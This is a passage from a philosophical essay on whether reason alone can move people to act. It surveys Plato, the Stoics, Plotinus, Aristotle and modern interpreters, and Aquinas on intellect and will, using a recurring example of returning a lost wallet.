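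Plato describes some people who fit Hume's account better. The financier in Book IX of the *Republic* thinks learning is worthless unless it makes money. In Book VIII (553c–d), a man ruled by love of money makes his reason crouch beside the throne like a slave and lets it calculate only how to increase his wealth. Hume thinks reason is and ought to be a slave in everyone, whereas Plato treats this as the condition of reason in a badly ordered soul.

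A Humean can accept this whole description but call the inclination towards truth a passion, as Hume did when he wrote about curiosity, which he called the love of truth. The two sides then disagree about whether a mind could grasp truths equally well without being inclined towards them. Hume can allow such a mind because he treats curiosity as a separate fact about human beings, but Plato cannot if the inclination is part of what makes something reason. People's enjoyment of learning doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is evidence only that most of us have the inclination, which both sides expect.

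It is also unclear how a love of truth would lead anyone to return a wallet. In Book IV of the Republic, reason's job is to look after the whole soul, which is different from doing geometry for pleasure. The best link between the two is in Book VI (505d–e), where Socrates says that many people would settle for what only seems just or honourable, but everyone wants what really is good. If so, a love of truth has practical consequences whenever the question is what would be good, because a person who wants to know the answer also wants what is good. Plato asserts this about every soul but gives little argument for it.

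Plato argues that the philosopher's preference deserves more trust than those of the money-lover and the honour-lover. Each praises his own life as the most pleasant, so Socrates asks who is best placed to compare them. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and honour comes to anyone who succeeds at what he pursues, but the money-lover has never tasted the pleasure of learning how things are. Only the philosopher is also practised in argument, which is the means of making such judgements. The claim about experience is the weak point, because someone whose strongest love is for learning may have handled plenty of money without ever enjoying it as a money-lover does.

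### Mackie's reading and the return to the cave

The twentieth-century philosopher J. L. Mackie found a more extreme view in Plato. Plato's Forms are eternal realities, such as Justice itself, that people grasp with the intellect and not the senses. The highest is the Form of the Good. Mackie wrote in 1977 that knowledge of this Form provides "both a direction and an overriding motive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anyone who knew it would pursue it, whatever her nature or other inclinations. Mackie thought this was why Plato could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power.

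Mackie held that ordinary moral claims presuppose values with this sort of power. He thought no such values exist, so the claims are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can believe in objective moral facts without attributing such power to them. Someone could grasp a moral fact and fail to act on it out of weakness of will. According to the entry, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces a motive strong enough to override all others.

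Whether Mackie is right about Plato depends on how seeing the Good affects people. In Book VII of the *Republic*, prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall. One of them climbs out and looks at the sun, which stands for the Form of the Good. Those who complete the climb do not want to return to human affairs (517c–d), so the founders of the city must compel them to come back and govern. Glaucon, one of Plato's brothers, protests that this wrongs them by giving them a worse life when a better one is available. Socrates answers that the law aims at the good of the whole city, and that these philosophers owe the city for their education, unlike philosophers who grew up elsewhere without help. Glaucon then agrees that they cannot refuse, because they are just and the demand is just, but they will take office as something unavoidable (520d–e).

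The philosophers' knowledge of the Good makes them strongly want to go on contemplating, and they agree to govern only after hearing an argument about what they owe. This is a problem for the claim that knowing the Good directs a person by itself, because they must also reason about a particular city before they know what to do. Mackie can answer that they need nothing else. Nobody pays or threatens them, and once they see that governing is just, they do it, although they would rather go on contemplating.

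He is less convincing when he says that a person's constitution makes no difference. Socrates compares education to turning an eye towards the light, which requires turning the whole body (518c). He also mentions clever but wicked men, whose minds see sharply whatever interests them and who do more harm the sharper they are (519a). They have the same power as the philosophers but point it in another direction. The rulers get to see the Good only after years of training that weakens their appetites and directs their love of learning. So if knowledge overrules everything else in them, this is partly because little is left to oppose it.

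### Intellect as a cause

Plato also asks what kind of cause a judgement about the good is. In the *Phaedo* (98c–99b), Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, complains about people who would explain his sitting there by his bones and sinews. He says that an opinion about what was best would have carried those bones and sinews to Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had not thought it more just to accept his sentence. He grants that he could not act on his judgement without a body, but he holds that the judgement is the cause of his staying.

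Plato's later dialogues apply this explanation to the universe. In them, *nous*, usually translated as "intellect", refers both to the highest activity of the human soul and to a divine principle of cosmic order (Long, *Nous*, 1998). In the *Philebus* (23c–30e), Socrates describes health, music and good weather as mixtures in which a definite proportion limits things that have no fixed degree of their own, such as hot and cold. He argues that every such mixture needs a cause, and that the cause that arranges the years, seasons and months deserves to be called wisdom and *nous*.

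In the *Timaeus*, a craftsman god, who is good and therefore free of envy, finds the visible world in disorderly motion and brings it into order because he judges that order is better (29e–30a). He has to work with materials that behave in their own ways, and Timaeus says that intellect persuaded necessity to bring most things to the best result (48a).

Plato does not add an appetite in either dialogue to make the divine intellect act. Timaeus does say that the god *wanted* everything to be good, but he does not explain how this wanting is related to the god's judgement. It could be the same thing, or something that always accompanies it. Timaeus also calls his account only a likely one, and a god without bodily appetites such as thirst is a poor guide to whether human judgement can direct action by itself.

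### The Stoic theory of assent

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, rejected Plato's division of the soul. They held that an adult has a single rational mind, and that even anger and grief are its judgements. Chrysippus, who led the school in the later third century BC, wrote most of the theory. His books on it are lost, and much of what survives comes from opponents who quoted him in order to refute him. In this theory, when the woman returns the wallet, three things happen before she sets off:

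1. **Impression.** Returning the wallet strikes her as the appropriate thing to do. Because she is a rational adult, the impression has a content that she could put into words.
2. **Assent.** She accepts the impression as true. She could also have rejected it or suspended judgement.
3. **Impulse.** Her mind moves towards returning the wallet, and she goes unless something prevents her.

The Stoics connect assent and impulse very closely. A summary of Stoic ethics preserved by Stobaeus, a late ancient compiler, says that all impulses are assents (2.88), but adds that the two have different objects. For example, someone who finds a wallet assents to the proposition that it is appropriate to return it, whereas her impulse is towards *returning* it. Plutarch quotes Chrysippus as defining a human impulse as reason commanding a person to act (*On Stoic Self-Contradictions* 1037f). On this view,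 once she accepts that she should return the wallet, she doesn't need a separate desire to do so. Not every assent moves her to act, since some, such as accepting that the wallet is brown, are not about what to do.

The Stoics explained passions in the same way. They thought that only virtue is good and only vice bad, so a man who grieves over lost money has assented to the false belief that something bad has happened to him and that it is appropriate to be downcast about it. Chrysippus compared such a person to a runner. A walker can stop when he likes, but a runner's legs carry him past the point where he decides to stop (Galen, *On the Doctrines of Hippocrates and Plato* 4.2). A passion can therefore get out of control without coming from an irrational part of the soul.

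Galen, a physician of the second century AD who sided with Plato, thought the Stoic view that emotions are judgements could not explain inner conflict. He cites Euripides' Medea, who is about to kill her children to punish their father. She says that she understands the evil she is going to do, but that her anger is stronger than her deliberations. If anger were a judgement, she would be judging both that she should kill them and that she should not.

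Galen also reports objections to Chrysippus from Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BC. Animals and small children get angry, but the Stoics held that neither has reason. If passion is excessive reason, something must make reason exceed its limits, and Posidonius asks what that could be. Grief also fades with time, although the mourner believes as firmly as ever that she has suffered a terrible loss.

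The Stoics explain Medea's case by saying that the mind switches between judgements, a reply usually traced to Chrysippus. In *On Moral Virtue* (446f–447a), Plutarch describes their claim that a single reason turns one way and then the other, so quickly that people mistake the alternation for two things in conflict. Medea judges that she should spare the children, then that she should have her revenge, and acts while holding the second judgement. The later Stoic Epictetus says that she thought revenge more profitable than saving her children, and that she would not have killed them if someone had clearly shown her that she was deceived (*Discourses* 1.28). His explanation is close to the one in the *Protagoras*, but concerns revenge instead of pleasure.

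Chrysippus conceded that a mourner's distress can weaken while she still believes that something bad is present. He suggested that the impulse to be downcast weakens with the distress (Galen 4.7). His theory can allow for this, because the mourner may still think that her loss is bad but no longer think that it is appropriate to weep over it. Galen treats the concession as a defeat, and Chrysippus himself admitted that some of these changes are hard to explain. If the mourner has not reconsidered whether weeping is appropriate, something other than judgement seems to have weakened.

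Rapid switching is also a doubtful description of steady temptation. The woman may feel drawn to the cash all the way to the owner's door without ever concluding that she should keep it. Seneca, a Roman Stoic, explains her case better. In *On Anger* (2.2–4) he says that people turn pale, shiver or feel a first agitation before they assent to anything, and that these reactions are not yet passions. Her attraction to the cash could be an impression she never accepts. This preserves the claim that she acts only on what she assents to, but it means something can pull at her before she has judged anything. The Stoics then need to explain why such a pull never grows strong enough to move her without her assent, as Leontius's desire seems to have moved him.

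### Plotinus on will and intellect

Plotinus, a Platonist of the third century AD, asked what it takes for anything to be up to us. Acting on desire is not enough, since animals and madmen do that. Adding calculation does not obviously help, and in *Ennead* VI.8.2 he asks whether the calculation prompts the desire or the desire prompts the calculation. If we use reason only to work out how to satisfy an existing appetite, the appetite still directs the action. He considers whether reason might instead produce a desire of its own.

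Plotinus holds that will and thinking are the same in Intellect, a divine mind that is always thinking and in which human minds can share. In *Enneads* VI.8.6, he says that in Intellect "the will is intellection" (trans. Stephen MacKenna and B. S. Page). What people ordinarily call will is a striving for the good. Intellect already has the good in its own activity of thinking, so for it, grasping the good and reaching it are the same act. Ordinary will imitates this. Human souls, Plotinus adds in VI.8.7, become free when they move through Intellect towards the Good.

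Plotinus would say that a mind that already has everything it wants still wills, although it seems to have nothing left to will. On his view, people want whatever they want for the sake of possessing the good, so a mind that possesses it has what willing is for. But the woman with the wallet does not yet have what she is aiming at. She can understand at the bus stop that returning it would be good, and she still has to walk to the owner's house. Plotinus separates such an action from the will and reasoning that come before it. In VI.8.5 he points out that courage needs a war and medicine needs the sick, although Hippocrates would have preferred that nobody needed his skill. Circumstances force good people to act, but do not force them to have the will and reasoning behind the action. He says these can be free even when the action only responds to someone else's misfortune.

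## Aristotle on how intellect and desire move us together

Plotinus looked for a mind in which willing and thinking are the same act. Some six centuries earlier, Plato's student Aristotle had approached the problem through animals, which, like people, go after some things and run from others. In *On the Soul*, he asks which power of the soul causes such movements, such as a lion crossing a plain to reach an ox or the woman crossing town to return a wallet. By "soul" he means the capacities that make a body alive, such as taking in food, perceiving and thinking.

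### Intellect, desire and the object of desire

In chapter III.9 Aristotle rules out several candidates for what makes animals move from place to place. The power to take in food cannot be the cause, because plants have it and do not move around. Perception cannot be the cause either, because some animals perceive but stay in one place all their lives.

Intellect looks like a more promising source of movement, but much thinking has nothing to do with action. Even someone who concludes that he should avoid something may follow his appetite instead, as weak-willed people do (433a1–3). Aristotle compares this with medicine. A person can know how to heal without healing anyone, so something besides the knowledge must put it to use.

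Desire does not settle what people do either. Self-controlled people have appetites but follow their intellect instead of acting on them. Hume would say that these people also have another desire, perhaps a calm one, that prevails over their appetites. Aristotle agrees that they have another desire, but he thinks it can belong to reason.

Aristotle's general word for desire is *orexis*, and he recognises three kinds: appetite for what is pleasant, spirit for honour, and wish (*boulesis*) for what a person thinks good. In III.9 he places wish in the reasoning part of the soul. Plato had also given reason a desire of its own, but Aristotle objects to dividing the soul as Plato did. If the soul had three parts, desire would be in each, and he thinks it absurd to break up a single power like this (432b4–7).

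In *De Anima* III.10, Aristotle says that intellect never produces movement without desire, because wish is a desire and anyone who moves as a result of calculation also moves as a result of wish. So he agrees with Hume that no one acts without a desire. But his remark does not imply Hume's further claim that the desire never comes from reason. In Sinhababu's terms, Aristotle accepts that action needs desire without saying that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. Thomas Aquinas later called wish "rational appetite" and identified it with the will.

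Aristotle has to explain how intellect and desire can both cause one movement. He argues that if they were two sources of movement, they would have to produce it through something they had in common, and he finds this in the object of desire. A thirsty man wants water, and his practical thinking starts from that water. He reasons back from it until he reaches something he can do now, such as picking up a jug, and he begins acting with that step.

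The object of desire therefore comes first in the chain of causes. It causes movement without itself moving, as water in a jug can draw a thirsty man across a room. Aristotle calls desire a moved mover because the object arouses desire, which then moves the body. He adds that the object must be something the agent could bring about by acting, and that it may be good or only seem good.

Calling the object of desire a cause is odd when the object may not exist yet. While the woman is walking to the owner's house, he does not have his wallet back. Aristotle answers that the object moves her because she thinks of it or imagines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) infers that, strictly speaking, her awareness of the object is the first mover.

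If so, cognition comes before desire in the order of causes, but Hume could accept this much, since people often want things only once they notice them. In the simplest cases, according to the encyclopedia entry, nature has built animals so that they feel pleasure when they perceive something that helps them survive, and then start to want it. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, adds that the same object can affect an animal differently at different times, as the smell of food is pleasant to the hungry and not to the full. He concludes that the animal's natural dispositions are the real starting point of its movements. These dispositions resemble Pigden's taste for chocolate, which gives rise to desires but is not itself a desire. A Humean therefore has little to object to in this account of hunger and thirst, and the disagreement is about wish.

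Aristotle also explains why desires conflict. This happens only in creatures with a sense of time, because intellect urges restraint in view of the future while appetite responds to what is at hand. A pleasure within reach seems good without qualification to someone who does not look ahead. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates used the nearness of pleasures to argue that people who give in to them have misjudged. Aristotle thinks the judgement can stay correct while appetite pursues what appears good. He even says intellect is always right. Since people often miscalculate, by "intellect" here he presumably means only the successful grasp of a truth.

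### Premises that end in action

*On the Soul* leaves the bodily side of the explanation to another work. Aristotle's short treatise *On the Motion of Animals* discusses how the soul moves the body. Chapter 6 lists intellect, imagination, choice, wish and appetite as movers and reduces them to two, intellect and desire. Perception and imagination can take the place of intellect, because all three are ways of telling things apart. Wish, spirit and appetite are all forms of desire. Choice belongs to both intellect and desire.

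In chapter 7, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He compares action with proof. Someone who thinks the two premises of a proof together grasps the conclusion at once. In the practical case, the conclusion is an action. For example, a man who thinks that every man should walk, and that he is a man, walks straight away unless something prevents him.

The most detailed example concerns a coat. A man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he ought to make a coat. If he must do something else first, and another thing before that, he begins with the last of these. Aristotle says that the premises of action concern either what is good or what is possible. For the woman with the wallet, they might be that she should return lost property and that this wallet's owner lives a bus ride away.

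People often leave out a premise too obvious to think about, and then they act quickly. In Aristotle's shortest example, an animal has an appetite for drink, identifies something as drink through perception, imagination or thought, and drinks at once. He calls desire the last cause of movement and says that it arises through perception, or through imagination and thought.

Aristotle held that thoughts and images affect the body much as their objects would, so merely thinking of something frightening can make a person shudder. They heat or chill the region around the heart, and a small change there has large effects elsewhere, as a slight turn of the rudder swings the bow of a ship. According to the encyclopedia entry, he identifies this heating and chilling with the bodily side of desire. It makes a gas-like substance near the heart expand or contract, which pulls on the tendons. The physiology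 is obsolete, but it shows that he did not think of desire as a push from outside the body.

Later philosophers named this pattern of premises the "practical syllogism" and often took it as a model of deliberation. The entry argues that Aristotle meant it as an analogy for what triggers movement in any animal, including those that never deliberate. On this reading, "every man should walk" stands for a desire and "I am a man" for a cognition. The pattern then closely resembles Davidson's pairing of a pro attitude with a belief, and a Humean could welcome it.

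The drinking example supports this reading, because appetite supplies one of its premises. The coat example supports it less clearly, because "I ought to make what I need" sounds like something a person could accept on reflection, and her wish to make a coat might then result from accepting it. Aristotle requires a desire in both examples, but he does not say that thinking can only pass on a desire the person already had.

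### Choice and what seems good

Aristotle says more about human action in Book 6, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he compares thinking with desiring. We affirm or deny in thinking, and pursue or avoid in desiring. A good choice requires true reasoning and right desire, and the person must pursue the very thing her reasoning affirms. The job of intellect in general is to grasp truth, but practical intellect must grasp it in agreement with right desire.

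Aristotle defines choice as desire that results from deliberation. He calls it "either a reason that desires, or a desire that reasons", and says that a human being is this kind of origin of action. People deliberate only about what they can still affect, so nobody chooses, for example, to have sacked Troy.

A state that is both reason and desire could be a single state, a besire, or two states that agree with each other. Aristotle's test for a good choice favours the second reading, because he asks separately whether the reasoning is true and whether the desire is right. A choice can go wrong in either way. A burglar may work out correctly how to get into a house, and a generous person may send money to a charity that does not exist. On the other hand, Aristotle says in the same chapter that choice *is* desiring reason, and he does not say which of the two contributes the goal.

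Aristotle also writes that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only thought directed at an end can move us. The older translation used here has "reasoning about means to an end", which makes him sound more like Hume than the Greek does. In the Greek, the thinking need only be practical and for the sake of something. Such thinking might work out how to reach an end, or recognise that something is worth pursuing.

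A sentence in the *Metaphysics* (XII.7, 1072a27–30) points towards recognition. To explain how a god can move the heavens without moving, Aristotle compares the god to an object of desire or thought. He says that we desire a thing because it seems good, rather than it seeming good because we desire it, and that thinking is the starting point. On this view, the woman at the bus stop wants to return the wallet because returning it seems good to her. A Humean would usually say that returning it seems good to her because of something she already wants.

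But the sentence does not settle the matter, because "seems" could refer to a considered judgement or to the way cake looks good to a hungry child. Aristotle has just distinguished the apparent good, which appetite pursues, from the real good, which is the object of wish. If things can seem good to the non-rational part of the soul, upbringing might determine what seems good, and reason would only have to find ways of getting it.

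### What makes the goal right

Aristotle seems to assign the tasks this way in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, where he says that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes right the things that lead towards it (1144a7–9). By virtue he means virtue of character, such as courage or generosity, which people acquire by practice. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the intellectual virtue of judging well what to do.

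Aristotle makes much the same point elsewhere. In III.3 he writes that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. In VII.8 he says that natural or habituated virtue, not reasoning, teaches people the starting points of action. Bermúdez quotes a fuller argument from the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other main ethical work. There Aristotle argues that no reasoning establishes the goal, which a person takes as given, as a geometer takes a hypothesis. If either reason or virtue must make the goal correct, and reason does not, then virtue must.

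Reason has a larger part if "the things that lead towards the goal" is read broadly, since these might include working out what the goal amounts to in a particular situation. A woman who aims to be honest still has to decide whether honesty means taking a lost wallet to its owner or handing it to the police. John McDowell and others have defended this interpretation. She might also use reason to compare a goal with her other goals and drop it if they conflict. Bermúdez accepts that practical reason does both, but points out that it always starts from something that already appeals to her. On this account, reasoning can help her choose which honest act to do, but it cannot make honesty attractive to someone who isn't already drawn to it.

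Jessica Moss accepts this consequence, arguing in *Aristotle and the Apparent Good* (2012) that trained, non-rational character sets a virtuous person's goals. Hämäläinen's *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value* sets out Moss's argument in order to oppose it. The argument relies on *phantasia*, usually translated as "imagination", which lets animals and people experience things that are not in front of them. In Moss's interpretation, imagination presents something as pleasant because of past pleasures, and to present it as pleasant is to present it as good. Someone brought up to enjoy acting honestly will therefore see honest acts as good without first judging that they are.

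Moss has two main pieces of evidence. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that a thing can appear good to people who do not believe it is good, because imagination and belief are in different parts of the soul. He also says that perception, like intellect, discerns things, so even an animal whose only sense is touch can discern. Moss compares recognising a good end to recognising a rose. People need reason to learn the concept of a rose, but afterwards they can recognise roses without applying the concept each time.

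This would bring Aristotle close to Hume. People would still want their ends because they found them good, but finding them good would be a kind of trained liking. The woman's upbringing would make returning the wallet attractive, and she would use reason to find the bus. Moss still leaves reason some influence on goals, because she thinks concepts help determine what people perceive.

Hämäläinen answers that discerning a truly good end is harder than noticing what one enjoys. Any animal can notice what it enjoys, but Aristotle says that getting things right in action is neither easy nor for everyone. He also says that judging between possible acts requires measuring them by a single standard, which only creatures that can reason can do. In VI.13 he writes that virtue in the strict sense is not only in line with right reason but involves it. A child who shares her toys because sharing has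 become fun acts in line with reason, but Aristotle asks more of a virtuous adult.

Moss could reply that VI.13 describes virtue as a whole. Reason would then be necessary for full virtue because a good person has to choose well among ways of being honest, but character could still supply the aim. So the passage does not by itself establish Hämäläinen's view. His argument about the texts that seem to support Moss is stronger. Aristotle says in III.3 that we do not *deliberate* about ends, and in VII.8 that *reasoning* does not teach the starting points. Both statements leave open that people grasp ends with a part of reason that does not deliberate or infer.

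Hämäläinen is less convincing on II.4, where Aristotle says that knowledge matters little for virtue compared with choosing an act for its own sake and having a steady character. Hämäläinen takes the word for knowledge to mean "form" and concludes that Aristotle is not discussing ordinary knowledge of good ends. But Aristotle uses the common verb "to know". A simpler reply is that Aristotle lists acting knowingly as one of the conditions of acting virtuously, so even here he requires knowledge.

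Both sides have difficulty explaining how the two parts of the soul work together. Bermúdez objects that interpretations like Moss's, in which non-rational character sets the goals, are hard to reconcile with Aristotle's expectation that the rational part will guide and command the non-rational part. Müller agrees with Moss that virtue of character is a state of the non-rational part, but adds that this state is a love of practical wisdom, which would explain why a virtuous person's appetites follow her reason. Bermúdez proposes what he calls indirect intellectualism. Reason might influence a man's goals indirectly if, for example, he decided that he was too fond of money and practised giving it away until he enjoyed it. His judgement would then have changed his goals, although his character would still be their immediate source.

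### Practical wisdom in carrying out an act

All these interpretations treat VI.12 as a statement about where goals come from, but *Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that the chapter is about something else. Aristotle begins it with a puzzle about why anyone needs practical wisdom. Knowing medicine does not make a person healthier, and someone who wants to be healthy can ask a doctor. In the same way, people who are already good seem not to need practical wisdom, and people who are not good could follow the advice of someone who has it.

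If practical wisdom only found means, the sentence about virtue and aims would not help with this puzzle, because people can ask others about means too. The article also points out that "makes the aim right" need not mean *discovers* the right aim. It could mean committing oneself to the aim, or acting with a proper understanding of it. Contrasting the roles of virtue and practical wisdom does not show that each role belongs to only one of them. A few lines later Aristotle says in similar words that virtue makes the *choice* right, but at the end of Book 6 he says that no choice is right without practical wisdom as well.

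According to the article, Aristotle solves the puzzle by distinguishing between doing what a just person does and doing it as a just person does. People can obey a just law unwillingly or by accident, but to act justly in the full sense, they must choose the act for its own sake. Practical wisdom is therefore still needed after the decision, because a person must carry out the act in a way that expresses her knowledge of what makes it fine. If a friend told the woman to return the wallet and she did so only to end the conversation, she would do the right thing without acting as a virtuous person would.

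This weakens the best-known evidence for a Humean Aristotle. It also changes the question, since Hume confines reason to work done before the act. But the argument concerns only one chapter and does not affect the evidence from III.3, VII.8 and the *Eudemian Ethics*. Even if practical wisdom guides how the woman hands over the wallet, one can still ask what made returning it seem worth doing.

### Seeing that an act is worth choosing

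*Desire, Reason, and Intellect in Nicomachean Ethics 6* (2024), an article in the *Review of Metaphysics*, argues that a virtuous person's goal comes from practical *nous*, the intellect at work in action. It rejects the two usual answers, that the goal comes from step-by-step reasoning or from well-formed non-rational desires. The article describes practical *nous* as a capacity to perceive, without inference, that a particular act is worth choosing for itself. This perception completes the work of practical wisdom. That work also includes a desire that belongs to intellect, which the virtuous person needs both to see the act correctly and to do it.

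Suppose the woman at the bus stop has noticed the address on the card and worked out which bus to take. She still has to recognise that returning this wallet to this man is worth doing, but she needs no further argument to recognise it. On the article's account, she sees that it is worth doing, and wanting to do it is part of what makes her see it that way. Her desire is therefore neither an appetite that her upbringing has trained towards useful ends nor a separate passion that begins only after she has made her judgement.

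This account fits several of the passages that divide the other interpreters. Aristotle can deny that people deliberate about ends, because seeing an end is not deliberating about it. He can also deny that reasoning teaches the starting points, because *nous* grasps them without reasoning. On this account the goal is the particular act rather than something general such as honesty, which agrees with his claim in VI.2 that making something always serves a further end but acting well is an end in itself.

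A key passage is VI.11, where Aristotle says that *nous* is concerned with "last things" in both directions (1143a35–b5). In proofs it grasps first principles that no argument can establish. In practical matters it grasps the last thing, which is particular and could be otherwise. Aristotle says that such particulars are the starting points of the end, that we must have perception of them, and that this perception is *nous*. He then advises listening to the unproved opinions of the old and experienced, because experience has given them an eye to see correctly.

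The chapter therefore supports the claim that intellect grasps something particular without inference and that this grasp concerns ends. *Aristotle on Nous's Role in Practical and Intellectual Capacities* similarly reads it as saying that *nous* grasps the individual target of practical thought. VI.11 is also a difficulty for Moss, since the perception Aristotle describes there belongs to intellect and not to the imagination that people share with animals.

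Aristotle does not say clearly what the "last thing" is. It might be the act itself, seen as worth doing, or an ordinary fact that matters for the act, such as that this wallet belongs to the man on the card. Many translators favour something like the factual reading, because Aristotle connects the last thing with "the other premise", which is usually the one that applies a general rule to the case. Conderana Cerrillo, in *Ethical perception*, argues that Book 6 includes both perception of facts that matter ethically and perception of what is ethically called for. The 2024 article's argument depends on perception of what is ethically called for.

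The phrase "starting points of the end" is also unclear. Aristotle explains it by saying that universals come from particulars. He may mean that a person sees the goal in the act in front of her, or that people form general aims gradually, by meeting many cases, so that someone who has seen enough lost things returned comes to value honesty. On the second reading, *nous* would still contribute to a person's goals, but it would not set the goal of each act as she does it. Aristotle also contrasts *nous*, which grasps definitions, with practical wisdom, which is concerned with particulars, in VI.8. Anyone who relies on VI.11 has to explain why Aristotle assigns particulars to *nous* there.

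VI.11 does not mention desire. The case for an intellectual desire has to come from other passages, such as the description of choice in VI.2 and the claim in *On the Soul* that wish belongs to reason. The best evidence may be in *On the Soul* III.7, where Aristotle says that an animal pursues what it perceives as pleasant, as if it were affirming something. He adds that the power to desire is not different from the power to perceive, although to be one is not the same as to be the other (431a8–14). He then extends this to thought, saying that when the thinking soul affirms that something is good or bad, it pursues or avoids it. If an animal's noticing that water is pleasant is the same event as its wanting the water, then perhaps a person's seeing that an act is good is the same event as her wishing to do it.

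The article also claims that this desire is necessary for seeing the act *correctly*, which is harder to reconcile with the *Metaphysics*. If the woman wants to return the wallet because doing so seems good, her wanting it cannot also be the reason it seems good. The two claims are compatible if they concern different desires. She may need a standing wish to live well before she can see what this occasion calls for, and seeing it may then give her a new wish to return this wallet. VI.12 supports this. Aristotle says there that practical wisdom is an eye of the soul that does not develop properly without virtue, and that vice deceives people about the starting points of action (1144a29–36).

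A Humean will welcome this, because if only people of good character see the act as worth choosing, then perhaps their upbringing gave them the desire and the desire affected what they see. A defender of the article can reply that people may need training to see that an act is worth choosing, even though the training doesn't make it so. A bird-watcher needs years of practice, and probably some enthusiasm, to pick out a warbler, but the warbler is there whether or not she cares about it. The comparison helps only if acts are worth choosing apart from anyone's desires. Aristotle assumes that some are, since he distinguishes what is good from what merely seems good, but Hume would not accept this.

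Weakness of will is a further difficulty, because a woman who sees that returning the wallet is worth doing may still keep it. If seeing this includes wanting to return it, then either she has not seen it properly or appetite defeats her wish. Aristotle allows for both. He thinks that appetite can interfere with a person's grasp of what she knows, and in *On the Soul* III.11 he describes one desire overpowering another. In either case he explains her action by what she grasps and what she wants. Bermúdez observes that no concept in Aristotle clearly corresponds to a will, so Aristotle has no power besides thought and desire that could decide whether she keeps the wallet.

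## The will as a power distinct from judgement

Many later philosophers thought that Aristotle's account left out the act of choosing. Suppose that two buses leave for the wallet owner's street at the same moment, cost the same and take equally long. The woman with the wallet has no reason to judge that she should take one rather than the other, but she still gets on one. Philosophers call this a Buridan case, after the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan and the story of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay.

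In the early fifth century, Augustine described a case in which people judge alike but choose differently. In the *City of God* (XII.6), two men with the same temperament see the same beautiful person, and only one gives in to lust. Augustine can find no difference between them except that one was willing to give in. A Humean would say that this man had a stronger desire, and an invented example cannot prove otherwise. But the example illustrates the voluntarist's claim that a person's choice may still be open even when her judgements and desires are settled.

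### Aquinas on how intellect and will move each other

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, tied the will more closely to judgement. He held that an animal's appetite responds to what the animal perceives, while the will, which he called rational appetite, responds to what a person understands to be good.

In *The Will*, question 82 in the first part of his *Summa*, Aquinas argues that nobody can coerce a will, because coercion goes against a thing's inclination and willing is itself an inclination. But he holds that the will necessarily wants happiness by its nature, just as the intellect accepts first principles. Wanting an end also requires wanting the means it depends on, so someone who wants to cross the sea must want a ship. People can be happy without most goods, however, so the will is free to want them or not.

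Aquinas explains how intellect and will affect each other in question 9 of the next part of *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). He begins with sight. We see at some times and not at others, and whether we see white or black depends on what is in front of us. Whether a power operates is therefore separate from what it does when it operates. The intellect determines what the will wants by presenting an object to it as good, while the will determines whether the other powers, including the intellect, operate.

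A woman understands that returning a wallet would be good, and she comes to want to return it. Because she wants this, she uses her intellect to work out how to do it. Aquinas compares the will to a general who is responsible for a whole army and gives orders to the captains of each company. The will aims at the good in general, which includes the aims of other powers, such as sight's aim of seeing colours and the intellect's aim of knowing truths.

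Aquinas points out that this seems to lead to a regress. People can only will what they have thought of. If they also think only when they will to, every thought requires an earlier act of will, which requires a still earlier thought, and so on. Aquinas answers that some thoughts require no earlier act of will. The woman, for example, noticed the wallet without having decided to. The series therefore begins in the intellect, and Aquinas adds that God is the source of the intellect's first act.

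Aquinas finds a similar problem in how the will starts to operate. A sick man wants to be healthy, thinks about how to recover, and concludes that he should see a doctor. His will has moved itself, because wanting health led him to want to see the doctor. But he did not always want health. If he had moved himself to want it, he would have had to deliberate, and he would have deliberated only because he already wanted something else. Aquinas concludes that something outside the will must have first moved it, and he argues that this can only be God.

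The answer about thought doesn't depend on God, since it requires only that some thoughts come to us unbidden, but the answer about the will is harder to separate from Aquinas's theology. A Humean could agree that a person's first desires come from outside her will and attribute them to nature and upbringing. Aquinas rules this out as a complete explanation because he thinks the will is immaterial and that no body can act on it directly. Someone who doesn't share that view has no reason to prefer his explanation to the Humean's.

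Aquinas denies that God's influence makes our actions involuntary. He thinks a voluntary act must come from within the person, but that its first cause can be outside her. God moves people to want the good in general, and they use reason to settle on particular goods.

He therefore explains freedom by how reason works. A good such as the cash has attractive and unattractive sides, and the woman can consider either. His *De veritate* adds in question 24 that people control their judgements because they can judge them in turn. If she concludes that the owner is rich and won't mind, she can ask whether this argument is good or just convenient.

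Aquinas deals with equal options in the same way. An objector in *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely*, an article of the *Summa*, says that a hungry man would not move towards either of two equally appetising and equally distant portions of food. Aquinas replies that nothing prevents the man from noticing some respect in which one is better. This will often be true, but it does not cover the case in which he looks for an advantage, finds none, and presumably still eats.

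Scholars disagree about how much independence Aquinas gives the will. *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas* (Bowlin, 1998) reports that the leading interpreters for much of the twentieth century thought he made the will an independent cause of action, at least in his later works, while more recent interpreters have argued that it depends on the intellect throughout. Bowlin thinks that Aquinas makes the will depend on the intellect in ordinary human action but treats it as independent in Adam's fall, which is hard to blame on a mistake in reasoning.

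The passages about ordinary action mostly support the more recent interpretation. Bowlin gives the example of a traveller who means to cross the sea. If three ships are equally seaworthy, he can pick any of them. If he judges one to be the best, it seems he must choose it, as long as he still means to cross.

### Scotus and the freedom to do otherwise

Aquinas's Franciscan critics thought this made the will unfree. If the traveller must choose the ship he judges best, he could have chosen differently only by judging differently. The same would be true of a sinner, and it is hard to see why she should deserve punishment for following the only judgement she had. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned a long list of propositions, including the claim that the will cannot refrain from what reason prescribes.

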